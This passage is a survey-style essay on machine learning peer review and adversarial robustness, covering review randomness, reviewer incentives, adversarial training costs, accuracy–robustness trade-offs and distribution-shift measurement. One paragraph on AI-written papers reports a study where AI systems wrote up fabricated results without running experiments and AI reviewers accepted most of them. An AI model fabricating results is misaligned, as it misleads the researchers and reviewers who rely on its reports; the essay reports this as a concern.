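The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Agreement was 50% on acceptances and 82% on rejections, where committee 2 rejected 101 of the 123 papers that committee 1 rejected. But committee 2 rejected 73% of all the papers, so random decisions would have produced 73% agreement on rejections.

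NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was about five times as large. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) found that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%). One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues also concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

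These results support Raffel's claim that luck matters a lot, but they do not support the idea that growth had made reviewing worse by 2021. Arbuzov and Bei's simulation of ICLR decisions suggests that luck has become more important since 2023.

Neither experiment tests whether reviewers can recognise a broken defence. If both committees lack an expert and accept the same broken defence, this counts as agreement. Testing reviewers' competence would require papers with known flaws.

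Randomness in reviewing can still discourage careful work, even if it favours no topic. Weeks of extra testing might greatly improve a sound defence's chance of acceptance if reviewers judged quality perfectly, but with noisy reviewing the same testing may raise that chance only from, say, 30% to 35%.

### What reviewers object to

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) suspected that recent progress had encouraged an attitude that "strong results excuse weak arguments". They thought reviewers may feel obliged to accept a paper with impressive numbers even if they see flaws in it. Each conference reviews a paper only once, and authors may send a rejected paper elsewhere without fixing anything.

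Lipton and Steinhardt also blamed the rapid growth of the field, though they call their explanations speculation. Inexperienced reviewers may insist on a new model design or be impressed by a theorem that has little to do with the results. Overworked experts may fall back on a mental checklist. Lipton and Steinhardt advise reviewers to ask whether they would have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. In the student's case the answer is yes, because leaving out the strong test raises the chance of acceptance.

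They also consider the objection that a fast, careless literature may progress more quickly than a slow, careful one. The paper that introduced AlexNet combined several techniques without testing each separately, and some later proved unnecessary. But the results were so good, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile. This argument is less convincing for robustness, because a broken defence doesn't work as claimed, whereas AlexNet recognised photographs well despite its unnecessary parts.

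Language processing offers better evidence of what reviewers write. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs several of that field's main conferences, has repeatedly told reviewers not to reject a paper just because it falls short of the state of the art. ACL-IJCNLP's *Reviewing Advice* for 2021 reported that some earlier reviewers had given low scores to any system that fell short of it. It asked area chairs to look out for this objection and noted that a paper could instead improve efficiency or generalizability, among other things. For its 2023 conference, ACL described better performance as neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system its conferences share, also welcomes negative results.

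Organisers probably keep repeating this advice because some reviewers make the mistake. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 684 reviews of 476 papers from ACL Rolling Review's 2022 data for "lazy thinking", the field's term for dismissing a paper on superficial grounds. GPT-4 picked out 1,776 suspicious passages from the parts of the reviews that list weaknesses, and experts sorted 500 of them by type.

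The most common type was a request for extra experiments without a good reason, followed by complaints about too little novelty and about language errors. Complaints about failing to beat the state of the art were not among the top three, but they were more common in the other 1,276 passages, which a language model sorted. The experts often disagreed about the type. Their agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, after Purkayastha and colleagues improved the instructions.

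The study doesn't establish how often reviewers reject papers for missing the state of the art, because GPT-4 selected the passages and many of the papers may have had other faults. Reviewers may also dislike a low score but give a different reason for rejecting the paper. Still, the results suggest that an obsession with the best score is one of several bad reviewing habits, and perhaps not the main one.

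Requests for extra experiments may matter more for robustness papers. Under ACL Rolling Review's rule, reviewers can fairly request more experiments if the existing ones don't support the paper's claim, and should otherwise list them as suggestions. Asking for a fifth dataset in an accuracy paper will often be unfair by this standard. The claim in a defence paper is that no attack within the threat model works, so asking for a stronger attack is usually fair. Reviewers who follow the rule can therefore still ask for much more from a defence paper than from an accuracy paper.

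Researchers who propose defences may also find it harder to answer reviewers in time. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied more than 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Among papers with low or borderline scores, those whose authors replied faster and at greater length were more likely to be accepted. This link could have another cause, such as better authors giving better replies. Authors typically have one or two weeks to reply, which may be enough time to produce a new accuracy table but not a good adaptive attack.

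Jung and colleagues also found that ICLR accepted 35.4% of borderline papers with mostly positive comments and 18.8% of those with mostly negative ones. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5, was almost the same for accepted borderline papers (3.58) as for rejected ones (3.61). This gives no sign that unsure reviewers generally let more papers through, though they might still do so for defences.

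None of these studies looks separately at reviews of robustness papers. The most direct evidence of a penalty would be reviewers objecting that a defence lowers clean accuracy, when the paper's purpose is to gain robustness with an acceptable loss of accuracy. Purkayastha and colleagues have no category for this objection. ICLR's reviews are public, so somebody could count how often it appears and check whether those papers do worse than others with similar scores. Without such a count, the claim that reviewers penalise careful defences rests mainly on statements by researchers like Carlini.

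### Failed defences and successful attacks

Carlini's remark that people don't accept negative results needs a qualification. In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) distinguish papers whose new method fails to beat existing ones from papers showing that an established method works less well than people thought. They believe that conferences publish the second kind more often, and one case they cite is the discovery of adversarial examples. The finding that tiny changes could fool accurate networks was a negative result about existing models, and a research field grew out of it.

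Someone who breaks a published defence can expect a much better reception than a student who breaks their own new one, even though both have negative results and the technical finding may be identical.

Attack papers can do well at major conferences. ICML (2018) gave one of its two Best Paper Awards to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which Athalye and colleagues broke most of the ICLR 2018 defences they examined. The paper offered no model with higher clean accuracy and mainly showed that other people's results were wrong. A single prize can't show how reviewers treat the average attack paper, but black-box attack papers also had a high acceptance rate at ICLR 2020. It is therefore hard to argue that conferences are hostile to robustness as a subject. The incentive argument is more plausible as a claim about carefully tested defences and honest reports of failure.

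There are reasonable grounds for treating failures more harshly. A new method may fail because of a programming error or poor settings, in which case the failure is little evidence against the idea. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same weakness, since a small gain may come from lucky settings or a convenient choice of dataset.

There is a stronger reply for defences. If the student finds altered images that fool the model, anyone can check them, so the failure is certain even if its cause is not. But Karl and colleagues accept that an obvious failure isn't worth publishing, and they would judge a failed method by how surprising the failure is and how well the authors explain it. By that standard, many broken defences would deserve rejection, because they fail in ways that researchers already understand. Carlini found no deep new lesson in how the thirteen defences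 had failed.

Karl and colleagues admit that conferences have rejected some of their papers for lacking competitive results, which gives them a personal stake in the question. Although they don't want most publications to be about failures, they argue that when failures go unreported, other groups waste time and computing power on the same idea.

Checking is slow, which weakens the argument that defence authors don't need to break their own work because attackers will do it and win prizes for it. Lipton and Steinhardt mention a similar idea, that some researchers could specialise in new methods and others in checking them. If three conferences each receive 50 to 100 defences a year and accept a quarter, about 40 to 75 new defences appear annually. At the rate of thirteen in two months, Carlini and three expert colleagues would need between six months and a year to test them all. Attackers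 also gain most from breaking well-known defences, so obscure ones may go unchecked. And a later refutation doesn't give the careful author the place that went to a broken defence.

### AI-written papers and AI reviewers

Reviewers' time is becoming scarcer. ACL Rolling Review (2026) says it faces a "reviewing crisis", with submissions growing far faster than the supply of reviewers. It received about 17,000 papers in May 2026, and 38% came from authors with no publication record that it could find. The organisers write in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) that neighbouring machine learning communities have the same problem.

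Liu and colleagues examine what might happen as AI systems write more papers and review more of them. They use a mathematical game with two groups. Authors choose between work designed to get accepted and riskier exploratory work. Reviewers choose between careful checking and shallow reviewing, which relies on cheap signs of quality. People or AI systems can do either. In the main example, acceptance is worth 1 to an author, and the other values are:

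| Type of work | Cost to the author | Chance of acceptance with careful review | Chance with shallow review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for acceptance | 0.1 | 45% | 65% |
| Exploratory | 0.2 | 65% | 45% |

When reviews are careful, exploratory work gives authors a payoff of 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, compared with 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 for work designed for acceptance. When reviews are shallow, work designed for acceptance has the higher payoff, 0.55 compared with 0.25. The two payoffs are equal when a quarter of reviews are shallow, so authors can start to switch to work designed for acceptance while most reviewers are still careful. Each switch adds to the reviewers' workload, and once more than half of authors have switched, shallow reviewing becomes the better choice for reviewers. Depending on where it starts, the community ends up either with careful reviewers and exploratory authors or with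 shallow reviewers and authors who design their work for acceptance.

The change would not show up in acceptance rates, because the conference accepts 65% of papers in both outcomes. But if an accepted paper designed for acceptance has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. Weak reforms may not reverse this. In the example, unless the conference paid reviewers enough for careful work, outside experts would have to check more than 75% of papers carefully to guarantee a recovery.

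Liu and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them. If they instead assume that work designed for acceptance is worth 1.2 times as much as exploratory work, the shallow outcome is better. The game is also not specifically about robustness. Like their exploratory work, a carefully tested defence takes more effort and does better with careful reviewers, but it may be much less adventurous.

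Some of the studies they cite are more relevant to reviewing defence papers. In one, AI systems wrote up fabricated results without running any experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers. In another, an auditor looked for flaws in research done by AI systems. Its accuracy was 53.7% when it saw only the finished paper and 81.5% when it also saw records of the work. Errors in defence papers are often in the attack code, so a human or AI reviewer who reads only the paper is likely to miss them.

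AI could also help if reviewers used it to attack the defences they review. In the student's example, easier testing alone changes little, because a paper that honestly reports a failed defence still has only a 3% chance of acceptance. But if reviewers ran a strong attack on every defence they received, an untested defence would break 80% of the time, and its chance of acceptance would fall from 30% to 9.4%, the same as if the student had tested it before submitting. The student would then lose nothing by testing first, and could avoid spending months waiting for a rejection.

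## The view that robustness costs accuracy, data and computing power

Robustness research may be harder to publish because of the problem itself rather than how researchers judge each other's work. Training a model to resist attacks usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs, the number most readers check first, and takes more data and computing power. If these drawbacks are unavoidable, robustness papers would be at a disadvantage under any review system.

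### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, after each batch of images. Adversarial training attacks each batch first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one problem inside another:

min over weights θ of the average of [ max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of error(θ, x + δ, y) ]

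The attacker looks for the change δ that raises the error most, and the defender looks for weights that keep even that error low. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255, their method works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training photographs and add a small random change to each.
2. Run them through the network and compute the gradient.
3. Move every pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the error, and trim any total change above 8 levels.
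4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Adjust the weights so that the network does better on the altered photographs, which keep their original labels.

The attack must be run again for the next batch, because the weights have changed and the old adversarial examples may no longer fool the network. Mądry and colleagues also tried a single-step attack, which takes less computation. At this limit, the network learned to resist that attack but not a stronger one.

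The repeated attacks make training slow. An ordinary training step has three parts that cost roughly the same: running the images forward through the network, tracing the error back through it, and computing the change to each weight. An attack step needs the first two. With k attack steps, the cost compared with ordinary training is therefore about

(2k + 3) / 3

or 5.7 times for seven steps. Ten steps are now common, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost at nine times. (The formula gives 7.7 for ten steps, but their version also trains on the unaltered photographs.)

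The network also has to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the strong attack, some learned only to give every image the same answer, although they could learn the task in ordinary training.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' large network reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this by about 8 points, to 87.3%, and gave 45.8% robust accuracy. That is a large gain in robustness, since ordinary networks typically score about 0% under the same kind of attack.

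Both numbers have since improved. In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues built a new model from Bartoldson and colleagues' model. As of July 2026, it was the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues | 93.63% | 75.28% |

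All three use the limit of 8 levels. The last two faced a stronger set of attacks than the first, so the table slightly understates the progress.

Amini and colleagues added a filter to the model without retraining it. The filter replaces internal signals close to their usual average with that average, which removes small variations an attacker could exploit. It also hides gradients, a flaw that allowed many earlier defences to be broken. They report that an attack designed for the filter lowers robust accuracy only slightly, but such results have often been overturned, so 73.71% is the safer figure for robust accuracy.

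Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured how much clean accuracy all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench categories lost compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at the 8-level limit, 8.5 points on ImageNet at the 4-level limit, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published score for the exact design, so used a related design's score.

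This comparison may understate the loss of accuracy for the best models. Bartoldson and colleagues used an enormous number of extra images, which would probably have made an ordinary model more accurate too. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 scores 99.5%, almost 6 percentage points more than the most robust model.

### A task where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no training method can avoid the loss. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1, and the model has to work out which from two kinds of feature:

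- One strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time.
- Each of many weak features equals the class times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. But the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the average is typically three standard deviations from zero on the correct side and has the right sign 99.9% of the time. Training for clean accuracy therefore produces a model that relies on the weak features.

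An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the weak features from around +0.03 to around −0.03. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a model that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The attack reduces the accuracy of a model that uses only the weak features from 99.9% to 0.1%.

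Tsipras and colleagues proved that no clever combination escapes this. Take any model with 99% clean accuracy:

1. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong feature is wrong and conflicts with the weak ones. The model may make errors on only 1% of all examples, so it must side with the weak features in at least four fifths of these conflicts.
2. In the other 95%, the strong feature is right. After the attack, the weak features point the other way, and the example looks just like one of those conflicts.
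3. The model can't tell the difference, so it again sides with the weak features at least four fifths of the time, and now it is wrong.
4. It is therefore right on at most one fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all examples.

(In the remaining 5% of attacked examples, every feature points to the wrong class. A model could get some of these right only by making errors on ordinary examples whose features all agree, which would use up its 1% for a much smaller gain.)

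In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ,

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

| Clean accuracy (p = 95%) | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The last few points of clean accuracy are the expensive ones, and unlimited training data would not change the table.

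Real networks behave in a broadly similar way. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues trained a network smaller than the one Mądry and colleagues used, against attacks of different sizes. Clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6% with training against attacks limited to 2 levels, 86.5% at 4 and 79.6% at 8. One would expect this if photographs contained many weak features that an attacker can flip, but it doesn't prove that they do.

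*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attacker in this task does not produce proper adversarial examples, as the paper defines them. The objection has some merit, because an altered photograph of a cat normally still looks like a cat. In this task, when the strong feature is already wrong and the attacker flips the weak ones, the result looks exactly like an ordinary member of the other class, so it seems odd to blame the model for its answer.

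### The need for more data

If the problem is a shortage of data, it can at least be solved in principle. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a task with two classes, each a cloud of points scattered around a centre. They set the scatter so that a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. They proved that any training method needs about √d times as many examples for robust accuracy, where d is the number of features. The exact factor also depends on how much the attacker can change each input and on some smaller terms. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each, √d is about 55, although real photographs do not follow this simple pattern.

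One example gives a very noisy estimate of the centre. On an ordinary test point, the errors in the 3,072 coordinates mostly cancel out. An attacker can push every coordinate in the direction where its error does harm, so the errors add up. Averaging more examples reduces the error in each coordinate and leaves the attacker less to exploit.

Robustness does not always require extra data. Schmidt and colleagues' second task uses features that are always +1 or −1, like pixels that are either black or white. The model can round every altered feature back to the nearer value, which removes the attack. This may be why researchers had early success on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white.

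There is no such shortcut for colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' network resisted attacks on almost all of its training photographs but on only 47% of new ones. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on training data and robustness and concluded that a model needs more examples to be both accurate and robust than to be only accurate. They caution that most of the proofs concern very simple artificial data and most of the experiments use only images.

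CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers now make more images with image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues' record model was trained on 500 million images, about seven eighths of them artificial. An ordinary training run that goes through the real photographs 200 times processes 10 million images. The robust run processes 50 times as many images and uses nine times as much computation on each, so it needs about 450 times as much computation for the same network.

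### The reply that both are possible

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods. The trade-off in the task that Tsipras and colleagues built depends on an attack large enough to make one class look like the other. To check whether this happens with real images, Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between any two training images from different classes. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

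| Dataset | Usual limit on the attack | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (fewer, broader classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For the last two datasets, they first removed a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every row, the distance is more than twice the limit, so no attack can turn images from two different classes into the same image.

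Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any data separated like this. It assigns each input the class of the nearest image. On CIFAR-10, the attack limit is 8 levels and the smallest distance between images of different classes is 54. After an attack, a photograph of a cat is at most 8 levels from the original and at least 46 from any image in another class, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

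The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image that could ever belong to each class. A real model has to label photographs of cats that were not in its training data, and these may be nearer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a dataset do not guarantee perfect results on all future images. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that even where a perfect classifier exists, current models may get their accuracy from fragile features, which robust training would then take away.

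So the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues show that the loss of accuracy need not be permanent on these image datasets, but they don't show how to avoid it. They did find that it can be partly reduced with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. On SVHN, adding dropout to a variant of adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reported a training method that improves both scores, but the comparison was with other robust methods, not with ordinary training.

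Results on CIFAR-10 also support Yang and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2024, clean accuracy rose by 6 points and robust accuracy by 28, so the first robust models had not reached a fixed limit. Researchers still don't know whether better methods can recover the last few points of clean accuracy.

### Whether lost accuracy is a fair objection

A reviewer may reject a defence because it lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 87%. If the real task resembles the one Tsipras and colleagues used, this objection is unfair, because no author could avoid the loss. If Yang and colleagues are right, the loss is a weakness of the method, but rival methods share it. In either case, the fair comparison for a new defence is with other robust models under the same threat model. Yang and colleagues' argument also gives reviewers a good reason to welcome a paper that recovers clean accuracy without improving robustness.

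Specialists already seem to compare robust models with one another. Bunzel observes that robustness papers rarely report how an ordinary model would do, because their authors write for readers who make that comparison. A reviewer from outside the subfield is more likely to notice that 87% is a poor score for CIFAR-10.

That reviewer could also reasonably ask who would use the model. Yang and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which mostly encounter ordinary road signs and very rarely altered ones. If robustness makes a car worse at reading ordinary signs, its designers may choose not to add it.

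A rough calculation shows how common attacks would have to be. Let a be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and assume that an ordinary model with 95.2% clean accuracy gets all of those wrong. Mądry and colleagues' robust model is right more often overall if

87.3 × (1 − a) + 45.8 × a > 95.2 × (1 − a)

This requires *a* to be above about 15%. For the most robust model in 2026, the threshold is about 2%, or 7% if the alternative is the best ordinary model, which has an accuracy of 99.5%. These thresholds apply if all mistakes are equally bad. If one successful attack does as much damage as a hundred ordinary mistakes, as it might for a face-recognition lock, the robust model is the better choice at a far lower rate of attack. The objection is therefore fair for a paper that proposes a model for general use, but much weaker for one about security.

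### Which groups can afford to compete

Bartoldson and colleagues work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Their record model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. By the conversion they use elsewhere in the paper, 10²¹ operations would take about a month on one high-end graphics processor at full speed, which chips rarely reach in practice. A university group could manage one such run, but the whole study involved hundreds of training runs and more than ten times as much computation as that model alone. A student who has to wait weeks for each result also can't try many ideas.

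Some robustness research needs much less computing power. Amini and colleagues needed less than two minutes per model to collect the averages for two of the CIFAR-10 models they modified, plus some time to tune the filter. They could do this only because other groups had released their trained models. Attack papers also avoid most of the computation, since an attacker can start from a trained model. The argument that robustness research takes more resources therefore applies mainly to new training methods, and it can't explain a shortage of robustness papers in general.

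Even very large budgets would not solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They also predict that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 processors. People also score only about 90%, by a rough estimate from three members of the team, because some attacks change these tiny images so much that a horse no longer looks like a horse.

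Whether reviewers take computing budgets into account matters a great deal to groups with less money. With the same amount of training computation as the previous record holder, Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%, using a network less than a third of the size. The further rise to 73.7%, about two thirds of the total improvement, came from a larger network and more training computation. A reviewer who compares only the best scores would therefore give more credit for the extra computation than for the more efficient design.

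## The view that higher accuracy brings robustness with it

If pursuing robustness directly has such large drawbacks, it may be sensible to wait for general progress to supply it. Some researchers think that more accurate models also cope better with unfamiliar inputs, so a method aimed only at robustness adds little. The imbalance in publishing would then be partly reasonable, because reviewers who reward accuracy would be rewarding robustness too. The evidence that accuracy brings robustness is strong for some kinds of distribution shift and weak for deliberate attacks.

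### ImageNet rebuilt

By 2019, researchers had been testing models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images for almost a decade, so the high scores might have reflected little more than familiarity with those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by making new test sets, repeating the original steps as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each photograph showed the right object. The researchers then chose 10,000 photographs that workers had approved about as often as the originals.

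| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Scores fell by 11 to 14 points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed, the kind of stability on which Hardt's defence of benchmarks relies. A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

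new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. For CIFAR-10, each point brought about 1.7 points on the new test. If researchers had merely been learning the quirks of the old images, the later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple way such a pattern could arise, though they don't claim it is the true explanation. Every image has a difficulty and every model has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, a model with skill s has

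accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 1, raising μ from 0 to 0.5 lowers a model of skill 2 from 92% to 86% and a model of skill 1 from 76% to 64%. Both do worse, their order stays the same, and the better model loses less. This would not work for an attacker, who looks for whatever is hardest for one particular model.

The size of the drop is less comforting, because it depended on which photographs were chosen. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for one new set, but 2.1 points higher when Recht and colleagues picked the photographs that workers had approved most often. Both new sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website, so the choice of photographs alone accounts for the difference of about 14 points.

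### Effective robustness

A paper may report that its method raises accuracy under a shift when all it has done is raise accuracy in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two:

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

The prediction comes from a line fitted to ordinary models. The formula for the rebuilt ImageNet can serve as that line for three invented models. (Taori and colleagues fit theirs on a stretched scale, which allows for accuracy having a ceiling of 100%.)

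| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the new test | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0 |
| More accurate design | 80.0% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 |
| Starting model with a robustness method | 76.0% | 67.0% | 64.2% | +2.8 points |

Only the robustness method does better than predicted, but the more accurate design labels more of the new photographs correctly. Someone who just wants correct labels should choose that design, and a reviewer could reasonably prefer the paper about it. The robustness method would still be worth publishing if it also worked on the more accurate design. Adding 2.8 points to that design's score would give 71.4%, more than either idea achieves alone.

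Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 designed or trained specifically for robustness, under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, meaning that software had altered existing images. Others were natural, such as the rebuilt ImageNet, photographs of objects against unusual backgrounds, and video frames.

On most of the natural shifts, models using robustness methods did little or no better than their clean accuracy predicted. Training on much more data was the main exception, but it didn't always help. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 scored 2.1 points above its prediction, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored 0.2 points below.

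Success on synthetic tests was also a poor predictor of success on natural ones. Across the models, effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet had a correlation of 0.24 with accuracy on software-damaged images and −0.05 with resistance to attacks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A reviewer therefore has reason to doubt that a method with a record score on ImageNet-C will help with photographs from a new camera. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) likewise describes methods that excel at synthetic tasks but still lose a lot of accuracy on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets.

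Robustness methods did help in some cases. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points higher than predicted and 5.7 points higher than the same model without adversarial training. Adversarial training also made models more consistent across nearly identical video frames. On one video dataset, such models scored an average of 6.7 points higher than predicted, but they had lost so much accuracy overall that they still scored 8.5 points below comparable ordinary models.

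### How far the line extends

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models. It reported R², the share of the variation in post-shift accuracy that the fitted line accounts for.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt version | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to its rebuilt version | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
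| Wildlife photographs to new camera locations, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| The same wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, neural networks and much older methods fell on the same line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under a shift, and changing a model's size or training time only moved it along that line. Miller and colleagues concluded that, where this pattern holds, researchers who improve clean accuracy also improve accuracy under a shift without trying to.

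They therefore want any method presented as improving robustness separately from accuracy to land above the line. This is fair, but it requires more from a robustness paper than from an accuracy paper. An author who improves clean accuracy has to raise only that score, while one who improves robustness has to raise the robustness score by more than clean accuracy predicts, and needs results from many other models to draw the line. Those results may already exist for a popular dataset, but for a new one the author may have to train the models.

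Miller and colleagues reject the idea that everyone should work only on clean accuracy. One of their exceptions to the link between accuracy and robustness is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images used to test breast cancer detection. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. They also point out that ordinary models usually have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks, however accurate they are.

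### What CLIP changed

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI image model trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP can label ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, by picking the best fit for each picture from a list of class names that the user supplies. The paper reports that CLIP narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural distribution shifts by up to 75%.

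CLIP achieved a much larger gain in robustness than robustness researchers had. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on the rebuilt test, while CLIP loses about 6. They add that years of intensive research had produced no technique that made models more robust on that test. CLIP is a general-purpose model, so its improvement is what the accuracy view would lead one to expect.

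But one experiment in the CLIP paper counts against the view. OpenAI's researchers fitted a simple classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, equal to about three years of progress, while average accuracy on the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose clearly on the rebuilt ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on the paintings and other renditions and by 3.8 on the objects with unusual backgrounds. A reviewer who saw only the ImageNet score would have preferred the adapted version and missed these losses.

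Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness, including the amount of data, the kind of images and the use of captions. For 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs, they recovered the text originally posted with them on Flickr. They then trained some models on the photographs with that text and others on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both groups followed roughly the same line relating accuracy to robustness, so the captions had not made the models more robust.

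In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a model on about 15 million other Flickr images without using a language model. It was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images was unlikely to explain the robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the more diverse mix of training images was responsible. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, published a year later (2023), still called the cause an open question.

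Part of the gain may also come from how people measured it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on the Flickr images. Each group looked more robust when the clean test came from the other group's training data. A model tends to score lower on a clean test that doesn't match its training data, so its predicted accuracy on shifted data is also lower and easier to exceed. When Shi and colleagues accounted for both clean tests, the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank.

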